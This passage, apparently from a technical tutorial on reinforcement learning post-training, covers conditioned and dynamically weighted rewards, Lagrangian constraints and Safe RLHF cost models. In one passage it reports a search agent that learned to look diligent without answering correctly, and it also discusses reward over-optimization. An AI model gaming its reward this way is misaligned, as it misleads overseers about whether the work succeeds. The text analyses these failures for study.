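In the mathematics runs, the conditioned length reward is 1 if the response is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. With a correctness weight of 1 and a length weight of $w$, the totals are as follows.

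| Response | Ordinary length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | $w$ | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | $1+w$ | $1+w$ |

In a weighted sum, brevity adds $w$ to the reward whether or not the answer is correct. Conditioning the brevity reward on correctness adds $w$ only if the answer is correct, which no fixed weight can do.

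The difference is greatest on hard questions. Suppose a model gets a question right 10 percent of the time with a long response and 2 percent with a short one. With the ordinary length reward, long responses earn 0.10 on average and short ones $0.02 + w$, so any weight $w$ above 0.08 favours short responses. With the conditioned reward, short responses earn $0.02(1+w)$, so only a weight above 4 favours them. On an easy question, where long responses are right 95 percent of the time and short ones 94 percent, the conditioned reward favours short responses at any weight above about 0.01. The same conditioned reward can therefore encourage long reasoning on questions where it helps and short answers on the rest.

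Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with the conditioned reward.

| Length weight | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

At equal weights, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of over-length responses from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent and the over-length share from 2.1 to 29.2 percent. On MATH, an easier benchmark, GDPO's over-length share stayed between 1.4 and 5.1 percent across all four weights, as we would expect from the example with easy and hard questions.

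Liu and colleagues report that the effects of changing weights also become more predictable after conditioning. On AIME, this is clearer for GRPO, whose accuracy and violations both rose each time the length weight fell. GDPO's violations jumped when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75 and then stayed at about 32 percent, with no gain in accuracy.

These runs also allow a rough check on the first sweep. Compared with the ordinary reward at equal weights, conditioned GDPO gained 4.6 points of accuracy for 12.1 points of extra violations. By the ordinary weighted sum, that trade is worth making only if the length weight is below 0.38. Of the four weights tested, only 0.25 qualifies, and the ordinary run at that weight fell 0.9 points short of the conditioned result by its own exchange rate. Difficulty may explain that shortfall, but it is small. (AIME was not the training data, and GDPO does not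 maximize exactly this sum.)

Conditioning also changes how much separate normalization penalizes each failure. In the earlier group of 16 responses, with half correct and one too long, GDPO lowered an advantage by 4.1 for breaking the limit and by 2 for a wrong answer. If the overlong response is one of the correct ones, the conditioned reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.24. Breaking the limit then lowers a correct response's advantage by 2.0, while a wrong answer lowers the advantage by 4.0 because it loses both rewards.

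The drawback is that the second reward provides no signal until the model earns the first. At 2 percent accuracy, 72 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so the length reward is zero in those groups. Wrong answers can also run to the maximum length without losing any reward.

A smooth gate softens the first problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent trained on five reward terms. One was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The others covered grounding in the retrieved text, the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. With a plain weighted sum, the training reward climbed to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The agent had learned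 to look diligent without answering correctly. Verma then changed the reward to

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,B,$$

where $f$ is the F1 score and $B$ the weighted total of the other four terms. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 for an F1 of 0.1 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a partly correct answer already earns some credit for good behaviour.

Verma warns that this gate still blocks almost everything if F1 is near zero on nearly every attempt. He suggests training on example solutions first or giving more partial credit in that case. Another drawback is that a wrong answer avoids the penalties for wasteful searching as well as losing the bonuses, because $B$ includes both.

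### Does normalization erase the designer's ranking?

Some designers express priority through a reward's range, for example by letting correctness vary over six points and format over one. Normalizing each reward separately removes that difference. With five uncorrelated terms of equal weight, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, the same as every other term, even if the designer meant it to come first.

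Verma's logs include four failed runs, G1 to G4, that seem to support the objection. All four standardized each reward channel within the group before combining them. Verma calls this method GDPO, for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO. G1 used the five original terms. G2 used channels for search strategy and became unstable or crashed. G3 added a gate and had learned nothing when it ran out of memory at about step 213. G4 allocated a budget among the channels according to their marginal usefulness and had learned nothing by about step 250. None of the four did as well as the gated single reward.

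Verma gives two explanations. One is that normalization diluted the correctness signal. The other is that the channels were correlated: good searches produced better-grounded answers but also cost more, so the standardized terms partly cancelled.

The logs are weak evidence for either explanation. They come from one project and one kind of task, and Verma has no measured best result for G1 or G2. The runs differed in more than the normalization, and an out-of-memory failure is not evidence about the reward. The successful baseline also used Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. Verma limits the conclusion to multi-turn retrieval and allows that the method might work where the channels are independent. The Dark Room study is better evidence that equal influence can do harm, because separate normalization there enlarged a nearly worthless prediction reward.

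The usual fix is to apply weights after normalization. In the five-term example, a weight of 4 on correctness and 1 on each other term raises correctness's correlation with the advantage from 0.45 to 0.89. The post-mortem on G1 to G4 doesn't give the channel weights, so it's unclear whether this would have fixed them. Weighting after normalization restores a ranking of influence, but in GDPO's sweep, which used this method, the model still traded accuracy for shorter responses.

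### Weights that change during training

If an easy reward reaches its maximum early, whatever small differences remain in it still influence training through its fixed weight. Several methods instead change the weights during training, based on different measurements.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure how much room for improvement remains. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalizes each reward separately and then uses the weights

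$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^\gamma,$$

where $s_k$ is the reward's average over the batch, rescaled so that 0 is its lowest possible value and 1 its highest. The exponent $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. If format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.40, $\gamma = 1$ turns equal weights into 0.05 and 0.60. A response with a standardized score of +1.5 on format and −1 on correctness would get an advantage of +0.5 from GDPO but −0.53 from SA-MRPO (before the batch step), so training would make it less likely instead of more likely.

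In 15 comparisons of mathematics training runs with Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 and had more over-length responses in 10. Each configuration was run only once. A further test used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with two or three runs per configuration. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks and average response length.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
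|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO cut response length by more than half without losing accuracy. Its lead over SAW is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points for each. GDPO's responses were much shorter, so its lower accuracy partly reflects a different trade-off between accuracy and length. The comparison did not include GDPO with a smaller fixed length weight, which would show how much of the gain requires weights that change.

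SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, measures relative spread. Its weights are each reward's share of the total *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

The method computes both statistics from the batch. A designer can multiply the result by fixed priority weights and use the method with raw rewards under GRPO or standardized rewards under GDPO. It is based on the idea that once a model has learned a reward, the remaining variation is mostly noise, which normalizing each reward separately would amplify.

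*SAW* reports that adding its method to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's tool-calling accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 percent, and adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 percent. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 points over GRPO and 1.0 points over GDPO. Each accuracy is an average over four evaluation runs, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary if the training were repeated. The format reward rose more slowly than the correctness reward in this task, although it looks easier to learn, so a designer can't always tell from the rewards' definitions which one a model will learn first. SAW sped up the learning of format once correctness had levelled off.

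SAW added less than 3 percent to training time, while a competing method that compares the rewards' gradients added about 160 to 190 percent. One limitation of SAW is that the coefficient of variation depends on a reward's zero point. The tool-calling correctness reward can be negative, so it has to be shifted before SAW can use it, and a larger shift would lower its weight.

COVER looks at whether the update is helping each reward. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, start from the effect of a small step. If the step multiplies each response's probability by about $1+\eta(s-\bar s)$, where $s$ is the response's combined score, $\bar s$ the average score and $\eta$ the step size, the average of reward $r_m$ changes by

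$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_m(s-\bar s)\big] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

A reward improves if it tends to be high when the total reward is high. COVER tracks a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the advantage after clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can go. When $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$ chosen by the developer, COVER raises the logarithm of that reward's weight in proportion to the gap, $c_m^*-\bar c_m$, and it never lowers a weight.

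Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With fixed weights, accuracy peaked and then dropped by 14.9 points to 35.8 percent. With COVER, accuracy dropped by 10.1 points and ended at 43.5 percent, while the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This run used a covariance target of 0.40. The covariance never reached the target, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74 percent of the total. A target of 0.15, within the covariance's usual range, did not reduce the drop in accuracy.

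The covariance also fails to predict some declines. Under fixed weights, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative, because the formula describes only one small step. In a summarization task, COVER failed to prevent a collapse in how much of the source the summaries covered. The need for COVER also depends on the model, since Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three mathematics rewards under most of the weighting methods tested.

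### Mastered or stuck?

A reward can stop improving because the model has mastered it or because the model can't improve further. The two cases call for opposite responses, but the statistics used to set the weights may not distinguish them. The table applies each rule to three uncorrelated rewards of 0 or 1 that start with equal weights. It also includes *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shifts weight towards rewards whose average is rising reliably.

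| Rule | Mastered, 98% success | Stuck, 2% success | Improving, now at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 1% of the weight | 65% | 33% |
| SAW | 2% of the weight | 86% | 12% |
| COVER, target above all covariances | weight rises fast | weight rises fast | weight rises more slowly |
| SPARD | share falls | share falls | share rises |

SA-MRPO assumes that unearned reward is still attainable, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They tested one such case by setting 30 percent of length rewards to zero at random, which leaves a shortfall in the length reward that no response can make up. Correctness fell by 2.1 points for SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$, compared with 5.9 for GDPO and 2.3 for SAW, so the shortfall did less harm than one might expect. Each figure comes from one run.

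SAW favours the stuck reward even more strongly because a low average makes the coefficient of variation large. With graded scores, it can make the opposite mistake. If every response scores close to 4 out of 10, the spread is small and SAW treats the reward as learned, while SA-MRPO counts 60 percent of the range as still to be gained.

COVER treats success rates of 2 and 98 percent the same because a 0-or-1 reward has the same variance at both. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy weight on 77 percent of steps even though accuracy had only levelled off at a high value. Accuracy ended at 83.0 percent, compared with 84.8 percent under fixed weights, so the mistake did little harm.

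SPARD shifts weight away from any reward that has stopped improving. This avoids wasting training on a reward the model cannot learn, but it can also reduce the weight of a difficult reward just before the model begins to learn it. With Qwen2.5-7B, SPARD averaged 50.0 percent over seven benchmarks, against 48.5 for fixed equal weights. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 63.7 and 62.2. Zhi and colleagues also reweighted the training data in these runs, so the gains do not come from the reward weights alone.

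Training on the stalled reward alone is a more direct test. When Lu and Jiang trained their model only on accuracy, it ended at 53.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent when all three rewards had equal fixed weights. The other two rewards were preventing the model from reaching the much higher accuracy it was capable of.

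## Constraints in place of weights: how a Lagrange multiplier works

Rules that change weights during training are based on a reward's average, spread or covariance, which don't show whether the current level is good enough. A developer can supply that information by stating a requirement, such as an upper limit on average harmfulness. Training then raises the weight on harmfulness while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it while the model stays below it.

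### The constrained problem

Suppose each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and a cost $c(x,y)$, where a lower cost is better. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d,$$

where the averages run over prompts and the policy's responses, and $d$ is the limit. A requirement that something be high, such as accuracy, fits the same form with its negative as the cost.

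In reinforcement learning, this problem is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward to maximize. The constrained version adds further rewards or costs, each with its own limit. If we treat a whole response as one action, the states are the prompts.

In a simple example, a single prompt has two possible answers. The detailed answer has reward 3 and cost 2, and the cautious one has reward 1 and cost −2. The average cost must be at most 0. A policy that gives the detailed answer with probability $p$ has an average reward of $1+2p$ and an average cost of $4p-2$, so the limit allows $p$ up to 0.5. Since the reward rises with $p$, the best policy gives each answer half the time, for an average reward of 2.

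A policy that always gives the same answer can earn only 1 without breaking the limit, so earning more requires randomizing. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), a blog post on the theory, describes this need to randomize as one of the main differences from the unconstrained problem, where there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic.

### Choosing a limit instead of an exchange rate

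With a constraint, the designer decides how much cost is acceptable instead of how much reward one unit of cost is worth, as a weighted sum requires. This is often easier because the limit can be in units that people already use. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics and required at least 99 percent of responses to follow the format and at least 99 percent to give an integer. It also required 75, 90 or 95 percent of answers to be correct, depending on model size. It would be hard to guess the weights that produce those percentages.

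The benefit is smaller when the cost comes from a learned model whose units are arbitrary. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limited the average score from such a model to 1.495 because that value gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Loosening the limit made responses more helpful but less harmless. A limit chosen by trying several values is much like a tuned weight. Safe RLHF, which uses separate reward and cost models, partly avoids this problem by training the cost model so that zero separates safe from unsafe responses.

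### The Lagrangian and the price of a limit

The usual way to solve the problem is to move the constraint into the objective. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training looks for the policy that makes $L$ as large as possible when $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes $L$ smallest. If a policy breaks the limit, the term in parentheses is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as we like. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest value of $L$ is its average reward, at $\lambda = 0$. So the best policy by this test is the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

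For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy's task is to maximize $r - \lambda c$, which is a weighted sum. The advantage is

$$A = A_r - \lambda A_c,$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages computed from the reward and from the cost. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out, existing PPO code needs only small changes to use it. The new part is a rule for the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big),$$

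with a step size $\eta$. Training alternates between the two updates. It samples responses, updates the policy with the current $\lambda$, then measures the average cost and updates $\lambda$. The adaptive KL coefficient of Ziegler and colleagues follows a similar rule, except that each update multiplies the coefficient by a factor that depends on the violation instead of adding to it.

In the example, the combined scores are $3-2\lambda$ for the detailed answer and $1+2\lambda$ for the cautious one. They are equal at $\lambda = 0.5$. The policy should always give the detailed answer when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and always give the cautious one when it is above 0.5, so a mixture can be optimal only at $\lambda = 0.5$.

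The value 0.5 is also the rate at which the best average reward rises as the limit is raised. For a general limit $d$, the best policy has $p = (2+d)/4$ and an average reward of $2 + d/2$, so raising the limit by one unit adds half a unit of reward. For example, raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 raises $p$ to 0.525 and the reward to 2.05. A designer using a weighted sum has to choose this exchange rate before training, whereas training with a constraint produces it. A developer who then thinks the limit gives up too much reward can reconsider it.

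The multiplier settles at a positive value only for limits between −2 and 2. Above 2, even the detailed answer always meets the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero. Below −2, no policy can meet the limit. With a limit of −3, a policy that always gives the cautious answer still exceeds the limit by 1, so the multiplier rises at every update and the reward eventually counts for almost nothing. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* set lower accuracy requirements for smaller models to avoid infeasible limits.

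### Why the multiplier can cycle

At $\lambda = 0.5$, both answers have a combined score of 2, and so does every mixture of them. A developer who knew the right multiplier and used it as a fixed weight could therefore still end up with a policy that always gives the detailed answer, at an average cost of 2. Any other fixed weight favors one answer, so the policy always gives that one. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multiplier is enough.

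He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected result, but only an even mixture can't be exploited. In the constrained problem, only the half-and-half policy has an average cost equal to the limit and so would keep the multiplier at 0.5.

The updates may not find this balance. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the policy adjusts fully after each change, and $\eta = 0.1$. At first the policy always gives the detailed answer, which has a cost of 2, so the multiplier rises by 0.2 at a time until it reaches 0.6. The policy then switches to always giving the cautious answer, which has a cost of −2, and the multiplier drops back to 0.4. After that, the multiplier alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy alternates between the two answers. A step size of 0.01 would narrow the multiplier's range to about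 0.02, but the policy would still switch completely from one answer to the other.

A policy that changes gradually can cycle too. The probability $p$ rises while $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and $\lambda$ rises while $p$ is above 0.5. By the time $\lambda$ is high enough to make $p$ fall, $p$ is well above 0.5, and it overshoots 0.5 in the same way when it falls.

Szepesvári simulated almost the same problem, with one state, two actions and a required probability of one half. He compared two choices of step size. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy converged to the right mixture, though with worrying oscillations on the way. When the multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between the extremes. Most papers on learning in constrained problems at the time used this second arrangement, which he suggests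 was because it lets researchers update the policy with existing algorithms unchanged.

Other remedies change the rule for updating the multiplier. The basic update adds up past violations, so it reacts late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that also uses the current violation and its rate of change, as an industrial controller does. The multiplier can then rise as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and fall before the cost has returned to it. Optimization researchers also use *augmented Lagrangians*, which add a separate penalty for violations to stabilize the search.

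### What a KL penalty changes

Cycling is so persistent in the example because the policy's best response jumps at $\lambda = 0.5$. The KL penalty removes jumps of this kind, as it did for weighted sums. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time. For a KL coefficient $\beta$, the best policy for a given multiplier gives the detailed answer with probability

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(3-2\lambda)-(1+2\lambda)}{\beta}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2-4\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

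With the weight fixed at $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives $p = 0.5$ as the unique optimum. Previously, no fixed weight could single out this mixture.

The updates can now also converge. The table shows the multiplier when it starts at 0 with $\eta = 0.1$ and the policy again adjusts fully after each update.

| Updates | No KL penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
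| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.498 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy after five updates gives the detailed answer 50.3 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier still cycles, because the policy responds so sharply that each step overshoots. Near the optimum, a small increase in $\lambda$ lowers the average cost by $4/\beta$ times that increase, so the updates settle only if the step size $\eta$ is less than $\beta/2$. For $\beta = 0.1$, a step size below 0.05 would work. With the penalty, the policy settles when the multiplier is updated slowly, whereas in Szepesvári's simulation, which had no penalty, a slow multiplier left the policy swinging.

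### When a fixed weight is enough

A fixed weight gives the same policy as a constraint if the weight equals the optimal multiplier and the combined objective has only one best policy. A KL penalty ensures that there is only one best policy.

Even without a penalty, a fixed weight can come close to the constrained optimum when the set of prompts is large and varied. Szepesvári cites a result that a problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states. If a whole response counts as one action, one constraint requires randomizing on only one prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts like the one in the example, but each has answers that tie at a different multiplier. With the right fixed weight, only one prompt is tied, and choosing the wrong answer there changes the average cost by at most 0.004. The two-answer example therefore makes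 fixed weights look worse than they usually are in practice.

The harder condition to meet is knowing the multiplier, because it depends on almost everything else in the training run. The next table keeps the limit at 0 and $\beta$ at 0.5 and changes one other thing at a time.

| Change | Multiplier needed | Average cost if the weight stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| All rewards doubled | 1.00 | 1.93 |
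| All costs doubled | 0.25 | −3.86 |
| Reference model gives the detailed answer 80% of the time | 0.67 | 1.20 |

Training a reward model for longer can stretch its scores, which would have an effect like the one in the second row. A developer using a fixed weight would have to notice the change and retune the weight, whereas the multiplier adjusts by itself. In the third row, the old weight makes the model almost always cautious, which keeps the cost far below the limit but loses nearly half the reward. However, the limit is in the same units as the costs, so any limit other than zero would have to double with them.

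The best policy can also depend on the mix of prompts. If half of them had only one possible answer, with a cost of −2, the model could always give the detailed answer on the rest and still have an average cost of 0. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best for every mix of starting states, but with a constraint, the right behaviour on one prompt can depend on how common the others are. A weight tuned on one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another.

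### Guarantees for the average and the final policy

As the multiplier cycles between 0.4 and 0.6, half of the policies always give the detailed answer and half always give the cautious one. No single policy is optimal, but together they form the optimal mixture. The multiplier averages 0.5 over the cycle.

The multiplier's update rule explains why the average cost comes out right. Let $C_k$ be the average cost of the policy at update $k$. The rule raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(C_k - d)$ each time (or lowers it by no more than the corresponding amount), so adding up $K$ updates gives

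$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training continues. After 100 updates in the example, the multiplier is 0.4 and the average cost over the run is 0.04. But the best policy for that multiplier always gives the detailed answer and has a cost of 2, so a developer who stopped there and released that policy would far exceed the limit.

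To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep the saved versions of the model and choose one at random for each request. Averaging the versions' parameters into one network would not generally give the same behaviour. Developers normally release a single version, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

Guarantees of this type also rest on the simplification that the algorithm directly adjusts how often the policy takes each action in each state. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the averages then converge because average reward and average cost are linear in those frequencies. They are not linear in the parameters of a neural network. For policies with parameters, the paper cites a bound on the average violation after $K$ updates that is proportional to $K^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. Some newer algorithms have guarantees for the final policy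 itself.

### Stopping rewards before they mislead

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues ran an early test of multipliers on a language model, which they presented at ICLR in 2024. They used constraints to prevent over-optimization, where responses get worse as the reward rises. They call the reward level where this begins the *proxy point* and use it as the limit.

The model, GPT-2, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the one in the dataset. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. The evaluation score averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original line and three of diversity.

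When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to these results and set the limits at its highest point, where METEOR was 0.23 and intent was 0.48. These joint limits worked better than the proxy points found separately for each reward, because the rewards are correlated and raising one changes where the other stops being useful.

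They then compared several ways of using the limits with PPO.

| Method | What it maximizes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence below a target |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each reward to its proxy point, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each reward at least at its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |
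| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most at its proxy point, and KL divergence below a target |

In ξ-PPO the multipliers can become negative, so a reward that passes its proxy point turns into a penalty. In μ-PPO a multiplier can fall no lower than zero, which stops training from pushing the reward up but does not bring it back down. To limit instability, the researchers bounded the multipliers between 0 and 1 for μ-PPO and between −1 and 1 for ξ-PPO.

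Over five random seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. The intent reward kept rising past its proxy point under μ-PPO, which may explain the difference. All-PPO scored lower, and its multipliers oscillated strongly. Its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints hold them down. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair, since the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights and ten to find the proxy points.

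When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both limits of ξ-PPO by 10 percent, to about 0.21 and 0.43, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Raising them by 10 percent also made the final score worse, because training increased the rewards past the point where they were useful, at the expense of staying close to the original model. Using constraints here meant choosing limits instead of weights, and the limits also had to be fairly precise.

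Weights tuned for one length of training may fail in a longer run, since a fixed weighted sum keeps rewarding higher scores. One experiment tested this by training PPO and the constrained method, ξ-PPO, for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but in one of its runs, after about twice the usual training time, METEOR fell below its limit and the evaluation score dropped with it.

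Finding the proxy points requires a measure of true quality, which developers usually lack. Moskovitz and colleagues shortened the search with a version that adjusts the limits during a single run, but it still needs the evaluation score. They chose the six measures so that too much of either reward would lower the score, not to model human judgement. In one sample conversation, a patient with a sore throat has just heard that someone will have to examine them. A reply that began by asking what was wrong with their food scored 0.67, and one that asked about a fever scored 0.70. The experiments show that multipliers can hold rewards near chosen levels in a small model, but provide only weak evidence that the resulting text is better.

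Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a larger model, Alpaca-7B (7 billion parameters), with this approach as a baseline for their own method. They replaced METEOR and the intent score with one learned reward model, and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They kept closeness to the original model as the objective and set the limit at the most cautious proxy point from repeated runs.

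The constraint held the learned reward near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to identify where over-optimization begins, and report the instability typical of Lagrangian training. Responses with the same learned score can differ in quality, so quality can change even when the score is held constant. In theory, only one policy is closest to the original model at a given average reward, so the gold reward should have settled once training reached that policy. The continued drift suggests that these runs had not converged. The test also used only one reward, so it did not examine the problem of balancing several, for which Moskovitz and colleagues had designed the method.

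## Separate reward and cost models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to stop rewards from rising too far. A multiplier can also balance helpfulness against harmlessness if each has its own learned score. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced this approach in October 2023 in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then trained a language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

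### Two rankings and a safety label

An annotator who chooses the better of two responses overall has to decide how much harmlessness matters relative to helpfulness. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, accurate instructions are the more helpful response and a refusal is the less harmful one. Two annotators could agree on both points and still prefer different responses.

In Safe RLHF, annotators first check each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm. They label the response safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

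*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same procedure for a companion dataset. Its rules for harmlessness always rank a safe response above a harmful one. The safety label covers the prompt and response together, so a response can count as safe without being a refusal, for example if it steers someone with a harmful question towards a better course.

In the Safe RLHF data, annotators agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. Researchers who checked samples of the work approved at least 90 percent of it when the rankings were separate, but less than 80 percent under the single preference. In *BeaverTails*, however, annotators who ranked the two separately agreed only 62.4 percent of the time on helpfulness and 60.9 percent on harmlessness, about the same as for the single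 preference in Safe RLHF. The data differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that separate rankings do not reliably improve agreement. The *BeaverTails* annotators agreed much more often, 81.7 percent of the time, on whether a response was safe.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model uses the harmlessness rankings, with higher scores for more harmful responses, and adds the safety labels. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful of two responses and $y_2$ the less harmful one, and let $s_i$ be +1 if response $i$ has the label "harmful" and −1 if it has the label "safe". The loss for the pair is

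$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big).$$

The first term puts the responses in the right order. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful.

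Suppose $y_1$ is harmful with a cost of 1, and $y_2$ is safe with a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.13 and the two label terms add up to 0.63, for a total of 0.75. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13, but the safe response now has a cost of 2, which wrongly classifies it as harmful. The label terms rise to 2.15 and the total to 2.27, so training pushes the costs back down.

The multiplier's update needs this fixed zero because it compares the average cost with a limit. A weighted sum doesn't need it, since a constant added to every cost cancels. If the costs came from rankings alone, adding 3 to all of them would leave every predicted preference unchanged, but a policy with an average cost of −1 would now exceed a limit of zero by 2. The multiplier would start to rise even though the responses hadn't changed.

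The zero threshold is reliable only to the extent that the cost model classifies responses correctly. The first cost model classified 95.6 percent of test responses correctly. Accuracy was 84.5 and 85.9 percent in the next two rounds of training, which used new responses and some deliberately difficult prompts.

### How training uses the two models

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for everything a model might write, so they replaced it with a limit $d$ on the average cost, which the model can meet even if some responses are harmful. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. The label terms make $\sigma(C)$ a rough estimate of the probability that annotators would call a response harmful. The estimate is 50 percent at a cost of 0 and about 5 percent at −3, so the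 later limit leaves a margin.

The policy update is PPO with the Lagrangian advantage divided by $1+\lambda$:

$$A = \frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. They are 0.5 and 0.5 when the multiplier is 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 when it is 4. Without the division, a rising multiplier would also make the whole update larger.

Dai and colleagues subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. If $\ell$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the combined score is

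$$\frac{\big(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell\big)-\lambda\big(c+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell\big)}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell.$$

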